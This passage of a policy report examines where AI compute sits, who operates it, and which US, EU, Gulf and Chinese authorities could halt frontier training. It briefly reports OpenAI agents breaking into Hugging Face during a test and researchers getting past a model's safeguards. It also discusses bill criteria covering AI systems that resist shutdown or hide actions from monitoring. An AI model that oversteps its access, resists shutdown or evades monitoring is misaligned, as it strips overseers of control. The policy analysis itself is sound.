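The census started from territorial jurisdiction because it is the kind a state can most easily enforce. A government can send inspectors to a building inside its borders, whoever owns it. But the census counted cloud regions rather than chips. By that count, China led the United States 27 to 22, although no Chinese region offered an H100. The census also omitted Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's, and it left open whether the cloud company's nationality matters as much as the location of the machines.

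In a later paper, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. They counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 could train models, up from 17 in the earlier count. Some of that rise probably comes from a wider survey, since the later paper covers nine providers.

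The three questions lead to different answers about a halt.

| What is local | Example | What Washington could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The site only | A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia | Order Microsoft to act, or refuse it new chips for the site |
| The site and the company running it | A cluster that a Saudi state company runs on Nvidia chips | Refuse new chips |
| The site, the company and the chips | A Huawei data centre in China with Huawei chips | Negotiate with the host government |

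Building a data centre on its own territory gives a government power over it without reducing the power the United States has. If a local company runs the data centre, the United States can no longer order the operator to stop, which is its quickest means of control, and if the chips are domestic, it also loses the slower option of restricting the chip supply. For stopping a training run already under way, who operates the data centre matters much more than who supplies the chips.

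### What an American operator abroad is worth

Under the nationality principle, international law generally lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, though this authority often overlaps with the host state's claim to govern its own territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far the principle could extend US authority over data centres abroad. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share was 56% by value.

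The United States has 54% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to an industry estimate. Adding 48% of the other 46% gives a possible American reach of 76%, or about 80% with the figure for AI projects. The share for AI may be higher still. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. With that estimate and the figure for AI projects, the same calculation would give 89%.

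These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, had little information on China, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects began.

A legal claim over an operator is also weaker than control of the machines. The nearest precedent, the US CLOUD Act of 2018, lets American investigators demand data from an American company wherever the data is stored, but it doesn't let them stop a computation. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate any claim over foreign data centres with the host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act.

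Many host governments now insist on full operational control of their sovereign clouds, and some on majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. American companies have responded with products that they say give more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and concluded that they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. For a halt, the important detail in these contracts is who can suspend a user. If a local partner holds the administrator accounts, an order to the American company may have no effect until the partner agrees to carry it out.

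### Stargate UAE and Humain

The two largest Gulf programmes are Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, and the projects of Humain, a Saudi state company. The table draws on Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) and Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The operators listed for Stargate UAE are those its partners named when announcing it in May 2025.

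| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | G42, an AI company under the UAE's national security adviser | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (51%) and Aramco, the state oil company (49%) |
| Who runs the machines | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain's own cloud business; at the Oxagon site, the Saudi company DataVolt runs the data centre |
| Main customers | OpenAI and Emirati institutions | An unnamed American client (50 megawatts); the neocloud Nebius (up to 50 megawatts, under a preliminary agreement) |
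| Plan | 1 gigawatt, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus | 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034 |
| Late 2026 | First 200 megawatts close to completion | About 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips due by the end of the year |

It is hard to tell how much of Stargate UAE is operating. In August an executive at Khazna, which is constructing the buildings, said it had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. But late that month The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called progress unclear and noted that everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only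 planned. Khazna has an interest in appearing to be on schedule, so a cautious reading is that the first halls were nearly ready but not yet in service.

Even those halls would be large enough for a frontier run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and CoreWeave each had between 900,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, 200 megawatts would hold 180,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 160,000 in the earlier example.

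Humain's order from Nvidia is small beside this, at 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, but 21,000 of those chips, due from mid-2027, belong to the new Vera Rubin generation. The whole order would match the example if these newer chips were about seven times as fast as an H100, and Nvidia's published 8-bit speeds are higher than that. A site of less than 100 megawatts could therefore soon be enough for a training run of this size, and a regulator that used megawatts to decide which foreign sites to watch would have to keep lowering its threshold. The unnamed American client has first claim to 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts.

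Humain's larger targets are much less certain. The company wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, about 20 times the Nvidia order. The ratings agency S&P expects most Saudi capacity to arrive later in the decade, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026).

### Whether Washington could stop a run in the Gulf

If OpenAI were training a model at Stargate UAE, the American government could order OpenAI to stop without needing the UAE's help, and OpenAI could end the run with its own software. The process would be the same as in Texas, except that an Emirati partner might object to the machines being left idle.

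A training run by an Emirati developer would be harder to stop. The US government could order Oracle to suspend the user, but Oracle would have to choose between obeying that order and siding with the host government, which controls the site. If Oracle obeyed and withdrew its staff, G42 would still have the building, the electricity and the chips. G42 might need weeks to take over the management software, and that delay could be the order's main effect.

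The US government has even less leverage at Oxagon. DataVolt will own and operate the site, and Nebius, the first customer to sign up, is based in Amsterdam. No American company could suspend anyone's access unless it was itself a customer of Nebius. The US government would have to rely on export controls, which affect only future chip deliveries.

Those controls still give the United States strong leverage, because both countries have received only a fraction of the chips they want. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance equals about 80,000 H100-equivalents, half the number required in the example. To get American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United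 States, according to Reuters.

The US terms for exporting AI chips to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain are meant to keep the chips away from China and bring money to America. The export licences could also cap the size of training runs, though this would be a new kind of condition. A cap would be easiest to add now, while both companies still need approval for most of their plans.

The Emirati and Saudi governments could act faster than Washington if they agreed to a halt. The official who controls G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he probably wouldn't need a court order to have a training run stopped. The Saudi state owns Humain through its investment fund and oil company. State control makes it very easy for a willing government to halt training, but it also makes it very hard for outsiders to force a halt.

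War has complicated these plans. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were considering replacing the single 5-gigawatt campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Scattered sites would be less convenient for a large training run, but they would be harder to monitor by satellite and inspectors would have more buildings to visit.

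### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU's main project is a set of "AI gigafactories", large public-private data centres for training models. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private money. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, so most could not succeed.

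A gigafactory of that size could host a frontier run. If its chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200, it would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat the Grok 4 run in roughly nine weeks. All five together would have about 1.15 million, which is probably less than CoreWeave already runs. The centres are also supposed to serve many start-ups and researchers. A run on that scale would displace most of them for about two months, which would be hard to hide at a publicly funded site.

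Europe's existing public machines are far smaller. LUMI, an EU supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 graphics chips. Even if each were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 7% of what the example needs. Changing suppliers can also make little legal difference. LUMI's chips come from AMD rather than Nvidia, but AMD is also American, and the US government controls its exports in the same way.

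Europe is more likely to gain independence over who operates its data centres. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the Act in effect aims to keep non-European providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. If the gigafactories followed the same principle, they would have no American operator to carry out an American order.

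European authorities would then have to stop the run themselves. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that is on the market, but that is different from stopping its training. A quick order would more likely come from the host country or from the public bodies that helped pay for the site. Those bodies could write a right to suspend large runs into the funding agreement. Stopping European developers from using Amazon or Microsoft sites in Europe would not require such a clause, because Washington and the host country could each issue orders to both companies.

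### China

China is the only country with a large stock of AI chips, its own companies to run them and a domestic supplier to replace at least some of them. Epoch AI thinks most chips belonging to Chinese companies are in China. No operator there would be subject to an American order, and the US government already withholds the best chips from China. The November 2026 rule on Chinese tenants abroad can limit what these companies rent elsewhere, but it doesn't apply to the machines in China.

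The estimates given earlier imply that roughly 60% of these chips were domestic. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 400,000 were legally bought Nvidia chips. Most of the rest were probably Ascend chips from Huawei, for which Epoch AI has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Smugglers may have added another 300,000 to 1.6 million, which would lower the domestic share to between 23% and 46%. China therefore still relied heavily on American hardware, though much of it arrived in violation of American rules.

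One million H100-equivalents would be enough for six runs the size of Grok 4's, and 2.6 million for sixteen, but a Chinese developer would find such a run harder than these numbers suggest. Many of the legal Nvidia chips are H20s, a version made to satisfy export rules, with about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Matching 160,000 H100s would take around a million H20s, and connecting that many would be a serious engineering problem. The smuggled chips are faster but probably scattered among many buyers.

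Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run the main public clouds in China, and ByteDance is another very large user of AI chips. Epoch AI counts Chinese owners as one group, so its figures don't show how much each company has. Three state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also run data centres. Huawei designs chips, builds clusters from them and rents out computing time, so an order to Huawei could do what would take orders to both Nvidia and a cloud provider in America.

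Beijing probably needs no new law to give such orders. Private companies own much of the compute, but Chinese regulators often direct them informally. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. This is good evidence that the largest owners will accept a sudden order that goes against their commercial interests, although stopping a training run would cost them more than stopping a purchase.

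Smuggled chips may be the weak point of a halt in China. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that illegally imported chips were more likely to go into private clusters than public clouds, because a cloud company that openly broke the rules could lose its legal supply from Nvidia. Owners who hide chips from American investigators may not have reported them to Beijing either. The Chinese government could look for large clusters by checking electricity use, but a site with a few thousand chips would be easy to miss.

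### Agreement between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments could each stop most of the training under their own authority, but neither has much reason to act alone, because the other country's developers would be free to catch up. A joint halt covering eight American companies and their Chinese counterparts would reach about 84% of the world's compute. If the smuggled chips are in China and Beijing could find them, the figure might rise to 92%. Deloitte cites a similar Oxford estimate, reached by a different method, that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI compute.

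On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The incident channel could help one government warn the other about a dangerous model, but it would not commit either to stop training.

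A halt would need much more, starting with a common threshold and a way to check compliance. China and the United States would have to believe each other's reports, even though the American sites are run by companies with a great deal to lose and some Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips. Concentration helps because inspectors from each side could begin with a few dozen very large sites, but it does little to show whether either country has a hidden cluster.

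### More governments to persuade

Sovereign projects make an agreement harder because they increase the number of governments that can refuse. In 2026 a deal between the United States and China would cover nearly every site able to host a frontier run. By 2028 such sites could also exist in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and several EU countries. Each government could ask for something in return for its consent, as the UAE did when it gave up its AI ties with China for access to chips. If even one government refused, developers could move their training there.

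However, nearly all of these countries still depend on American technology. American companies designed the graphics chips in every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips. American firms also had some role, as operator, owner, funder or supplier, in 93% of the value of AI projects outside the United States. On this view, even a government that calls its data centre sovereign will hesitate to defy the country that supplies the next generation of chips.

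That dependence varies by country. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Washington could influence those projects only through chip exports and diplomacy, and Taiwan itself manufactures most of the advanced chips.

Deloitte expects the share of AI compute controlled by companies from outside the United States and China to double from 10% to 20% by 2030. S&P forecasts only 2 to 3 gigawatts of new capacity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia by that year, less than 2% of the world's total. At the 2025 ratio of chips to power, though, this would be 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than a dozen training runs the size of Grok 4's.

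Gulf and European governments want their data centres mainly so that their own ministries and companies can use AI, which they could keep doing under a halt that allowed inference. The United States could keep selling them chips on condition that they allowed inspections and refused large training runs. If a halt also ended chip sales, those governments would lose most of their reason to cooperate.

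## American bills and existing powers to order a halt

Congress has passed no law that expressly lets an official stop frontier training. As of July 2026, only state laws and general-purpose statutes applied to AI in the United States, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In 2024, officials and legislators tried to put duties on the companies that own the computers used for training, but most of the bills introduced in 2026 deal with developers instead.

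### Attempts to bind compute owners in 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. It would have required providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer rented machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have ordered providers to restrict or close accounts, but only for foreign customers or countries linked to malicious cyber activity, so it could not have used the rule to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training models.

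The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. Donald Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on training. He left in place his own January 2021 order, which called for the identity checks.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats reporting duties like these as a first stage. Developers would later have to submit a risk assessment before a large run, and eventually get a regulator's approval. Auditors would check usage reports from the largest data centres, and the government would halt any undeclared run. Both the developer and the data centre could face sanctions. Once approval was required, the government could stop new runs by withholding it, without having to show that a particular run was dangerous.

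California came closer to giving providers an off switch. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill applied when a customer rented enough compute to train a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator of the cluster would have had to:

- record who the customer was and its business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
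- keep records of the customer's access;
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill defined a cluster as a group of machines joined by fast links, with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 50,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks at a fifth of their peak speed. CoreWeave's average site at the end of 2025 would have been well below the threshold. A bill in the U.S. Congress of 2023–24 used the same figure to define a "covered data center".

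California's SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing, but it would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could only have sued companies that broke the law. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down their own training, so a company like Google could not have avoided the requirement by using its own machines.

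Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use and could miss dangerous smaller ones. A halt could also miss dangerous smaller models if its compute threshold doesn't fall as algorithms improve. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't impose a shutdown duty on cluster operators. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. His federal agenda, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes independently verified safety standards and fines but doesn't mention cluster operators.

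### Three federal bills

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Data Center Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | H.R. 9917 | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 |
| First introduced | July 2026 | September 2026 | March 2026 |
| Whom it binds | Large companies that offer a costly AI system to others | Anyone who develops or deploys superintelligence or advanced AI | Anyone who builds or upgrades an AI data centre |
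| What triggers it | A serious incident outside testing | Enactment | Enactment |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison for people, a "corporate death penalty" for companies | None stated |
| Does it reach cloud providers? | Only if they sell access to a covered system | No specific duty in the sponsors' summary | Yes, as builders and owners |
| Does it reach unreleased models? | Probably not | Yes | Only by limiting new machines |
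| Status in December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In committee |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The department could order a company to take such steps after a "covered incident", which could be interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, a system's concealment of its actions from monitoring, or a loss of control.

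The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. At $5 per chip per hour, the price SpaceX reportedly asked for its H200s, $100 million would rent about 9,300 chips for 90 days, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations on the earlier assumptions. Because the threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it would rise as rental prices fell, and vice versa.

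A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model for its first year on the market, because it had no revenue the year before. The department might be able to close this gap, since it would have to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have applied to that incident. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

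For the same reason, the bill would be a poor basis for a general halt. The department could act only after an incident, and only against the company responsible for it. The orders listed in the bill concern running a model, but the bill says that an order "may include" them, so the department could argue that it may also stop training. The bill mentions reducing the compute given to a system, but as something for the department to consider in its rules.

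Cloud providers would fall under the bill when they sell access to a model. For example, Amazon offers Claude to its own customers, so the department could order Amazon to stop if its revenue from this were high enough. Renting Anthropic the chips for a training run would not make Amazon a covered company. But the department could issue subpoenas, apparently to anyone with relevant documents, so it could ask Amazon for records when checking whether Anthropic had complied.

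The bill's procedure is better suited to a halt than its trigger is. The company would have to carry out an order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department didn't decide within five days. The company would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

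A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A developer near the end of a valuable run might be tempted to pay and keep training. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue for a court order. Defying that would be contempt of court, which the company could not treat as a business expense.

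A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would reach training more directly by letting the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a frontier model. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the "emergency order" could cover development and internal use as well as deployment, if the secretary found that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore stop a training run before anyone was harmed. To stop every developer, though, the secretary would probably have to make that finding about each one and defend it in court.

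### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a bill that comes much closer to a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department wrote rules and set up reviews. Developers would then need government authorisation to build such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order that a dangerous system be disconnected from the internet or disabled.

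The pause reportedly applies to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, though the sponsors' summary gives no figure. A run of that size needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, one-fiftieth of the number in the Grok 4 example. Many neoclouds and sovereign AI projects have that many chips, so enforcing the pause would require monitoring far more than a handful of sites.

The scope of the permanent ban is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system would also count if someone could easily modify it to meet the first criterion. Crowell & Moring lists narrower criteria, including the abilities to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and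 keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If one of these abilities were enough, the ban might already cover some existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a system needed all of them, the ban might not cover any existing model.

The bill bans development itself, so it would apply even to models that no customer ever uses. The new department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though that destruction would be hard to verify. The pause on development would begin before the department exists. The Justice Department could presumably prosecute violations in the meantime, but it would need technical help to find a hidden training run.

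The summary applies the penalties to any person or entity that violates or tries to "circumvent" the bans. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted a forbidden run might be liable, but the summary doesn't require providers to check what their customers do. The threat of prison could still make providers cautious, since an executive who would risk a fine to keep Anthropic's business might well refuse to risk a long sentence.

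### The data-centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced in March 2026, would forbid anyone to start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. The ban covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts whose racks or cooling suit AI chips, whatever the owner uses it for. At the ratio of chips to power that OpenAI and CoreWeave had in 2025, 20 megawatts is enough for about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

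In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". But it would let developers keep training models in every existing data centre. If 72% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, those chips would be enough in theory for about 90 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms. The moratorium would mainly stop the stock of chips from growing, which would matter more the longer it lasted.

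It would also require the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Since few countries are likely to pass such laws quickly, Nvidia would lose most of its legal market for new AI chips at home and abroad. This would come close to the production moratorium some campaigners want, without a ban on making chips. The export ban would probably also slow the growth of computing power outside American control.

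To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws on several different matters, including federal safety approval for AI products, protection for workers and a local veto over data centres. An opponent could fairly object that disputes over electricity bills or labour standards might prolong the moratorium after the safety concerns had been met. A supporter could answer that the moratorium would give Congress a strong reason to deal with these matters together.

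The bill has no penalty clause. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the risk of being refused a future permit might not deter a company that already had its permits. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's energy use and "all financial vehicles" involved in its operation. These reports could help officials enforcing a later halt find out who owned a site like Abilene.

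### What the president could order without a new law

The closest example of the government using existing powers is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic shut out all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

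Export law might also slow training within the United States. It generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export, so the department could require a licence before foreign employees worked on a frontier run. This could affect many AI researchers, since many are foreign nationals, but a developer could continue the run with American staff.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 offers broader powers. Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in property in which a foreigner has any interest. The 2024 cloud proposal rested on this law. It might support a halt because its wording is very broad, OpenAI and Anthropic have foreign investors and customers, and judges often defer to presidents on national security. But when an American company trains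 a model in Texas, the threat arguably doesn't come mainly from abroad. The law also exempts information, and a developer might claim that this covers a model's weights, though renting the machines to train it looks less like an exchange of information.

The closest test in court came in 2020, when the first Trump administration used this law to forbid American companies to provide internet hosting for ByteDance's app TikTok. Federal judges in Pennsylvania and Washington blocked the ban, partly because of the exemption for information. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. That decision probably matters less for a halt, because the law expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions.

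In 2024 Congress passed a law banning companies from hosting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and American companies kept hosting the app. A law aimed at hosting companies can therefore survive a court challenge and still have little effect if the president won't enforce it.

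The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president decide who receives scarce materials, services and facilities when national defence requires it. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The president might use the law to order cloud providers to keep large groups of chips away from training. To control a civilian market this way, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise without serious disruption. AI chips are scarce, but Congress wrote the law to help the government obtain supplies for defence, and a court might doubt that it also lets the government keep those supplies unused. Critics already thought the Biden administration had stretched the law by using it to require reports on large training runs.

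The Defense Production Act and the emergency powers law both protect companies from claims for obeying an order. If the president used either to make Amazon withhold machines from Anthropic, Anthropic would find it much harder to sue for breach of contract. But the Defense Production Act's penalties for a wilful violation are small, at up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the government would probably need a court order against a company that refused.

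A developer could also challenge an order under the Constitution. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power. The court has since become more willing to require clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. A halt that idled billions of dollars' worth of chips would surely be such a decision.

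Free speech arguments against a halt look weaker. Some courts treated computer code as speech in encryption disputes in the 1990s, but a halt based on the size of a training run wouldn't depend on the content of the model's output. Developers might also demand compensation for their idle machines. Courts seldom grant it for a temporary restriction that leaves the property with other uses, and developers could still use the machines for inference if the halt allowed it.

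Even if the government eventually won a lawsuit over the order, the developer could finish a 90-day run while the case continued if a judge suspended the order at once. Export law helps the government because it excludes most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency's decision. The developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as critics of the November 2026 rule on remote access might.

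The president already has some power to interrupt a developer's business, but the legal basis for a general order to stop domestic training is uncertain. Trump has shown no wish to test whether he could issue one. His June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

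### The EU's powers over models on its market

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.4 billion based on its annualized second-quarter revenue. The news site Forkast reports that the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

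These powers don't depend on where a model was trained or who owned the chips. A developer that trains in Texas and sells in France has to comply, and the Commission doesn't need Amazon's help or the US government's consent. But the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can't stop a training run.

The Commission may still learn of a large run early. A developer has to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach 10^25 operations, and companies usually plan their compute before training begins. An official could use that time to prepare an evaluation or warn another government. A developer that never intends to sell the model in Europe has much less reason to notify the Commission. It could train the model elsewhere, use it for its own research and give up only its European sales.

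European enforcement could still support an American halt. If the EU barred models trained in breach of the halt, a developer that moved its training abroad would lose a large market. This would be a stronger deterrent to a company that wanted to sell its model than to one that wanted the model for its own use.

### The position after the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. These results show strong concern, though much of it may be about electricity and land use rather than dangerous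 models.

Supporters of a ban include people who build the technology, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar also want agreements with other countries to address the worry that an American pause would let China catch up.

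Trump argues that the growth expected from AI is too valuable to hold back. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some Republicans take a middle position. Moran supports a kill switch but says that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs, which suggests that senators are more interested in managing data centre construction than in stopping it.

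If Trump vetoed a halt, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If every member voted and Democrats stayed united, they would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would also need a few Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate.

Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. New limits on chip exports look more likely to pass, because leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting Chinese companies access to them.

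In the new Congress, Democrats will first have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would reduce their committees' authority. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Losing him would make it harder to win the Republican votes that any of these bills needs. Developers generally want a single national rule, while Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

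A narrow emergency power has a better chance of becoming law than a general pause because it already has sponsors in both parties. But the homeland security secretary would decide whether to use that power under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the commerce secretary would decide under the FRONTIER Act. Until January 2029, both secretaries are likely to serve under a president who opposes slowing AI down.
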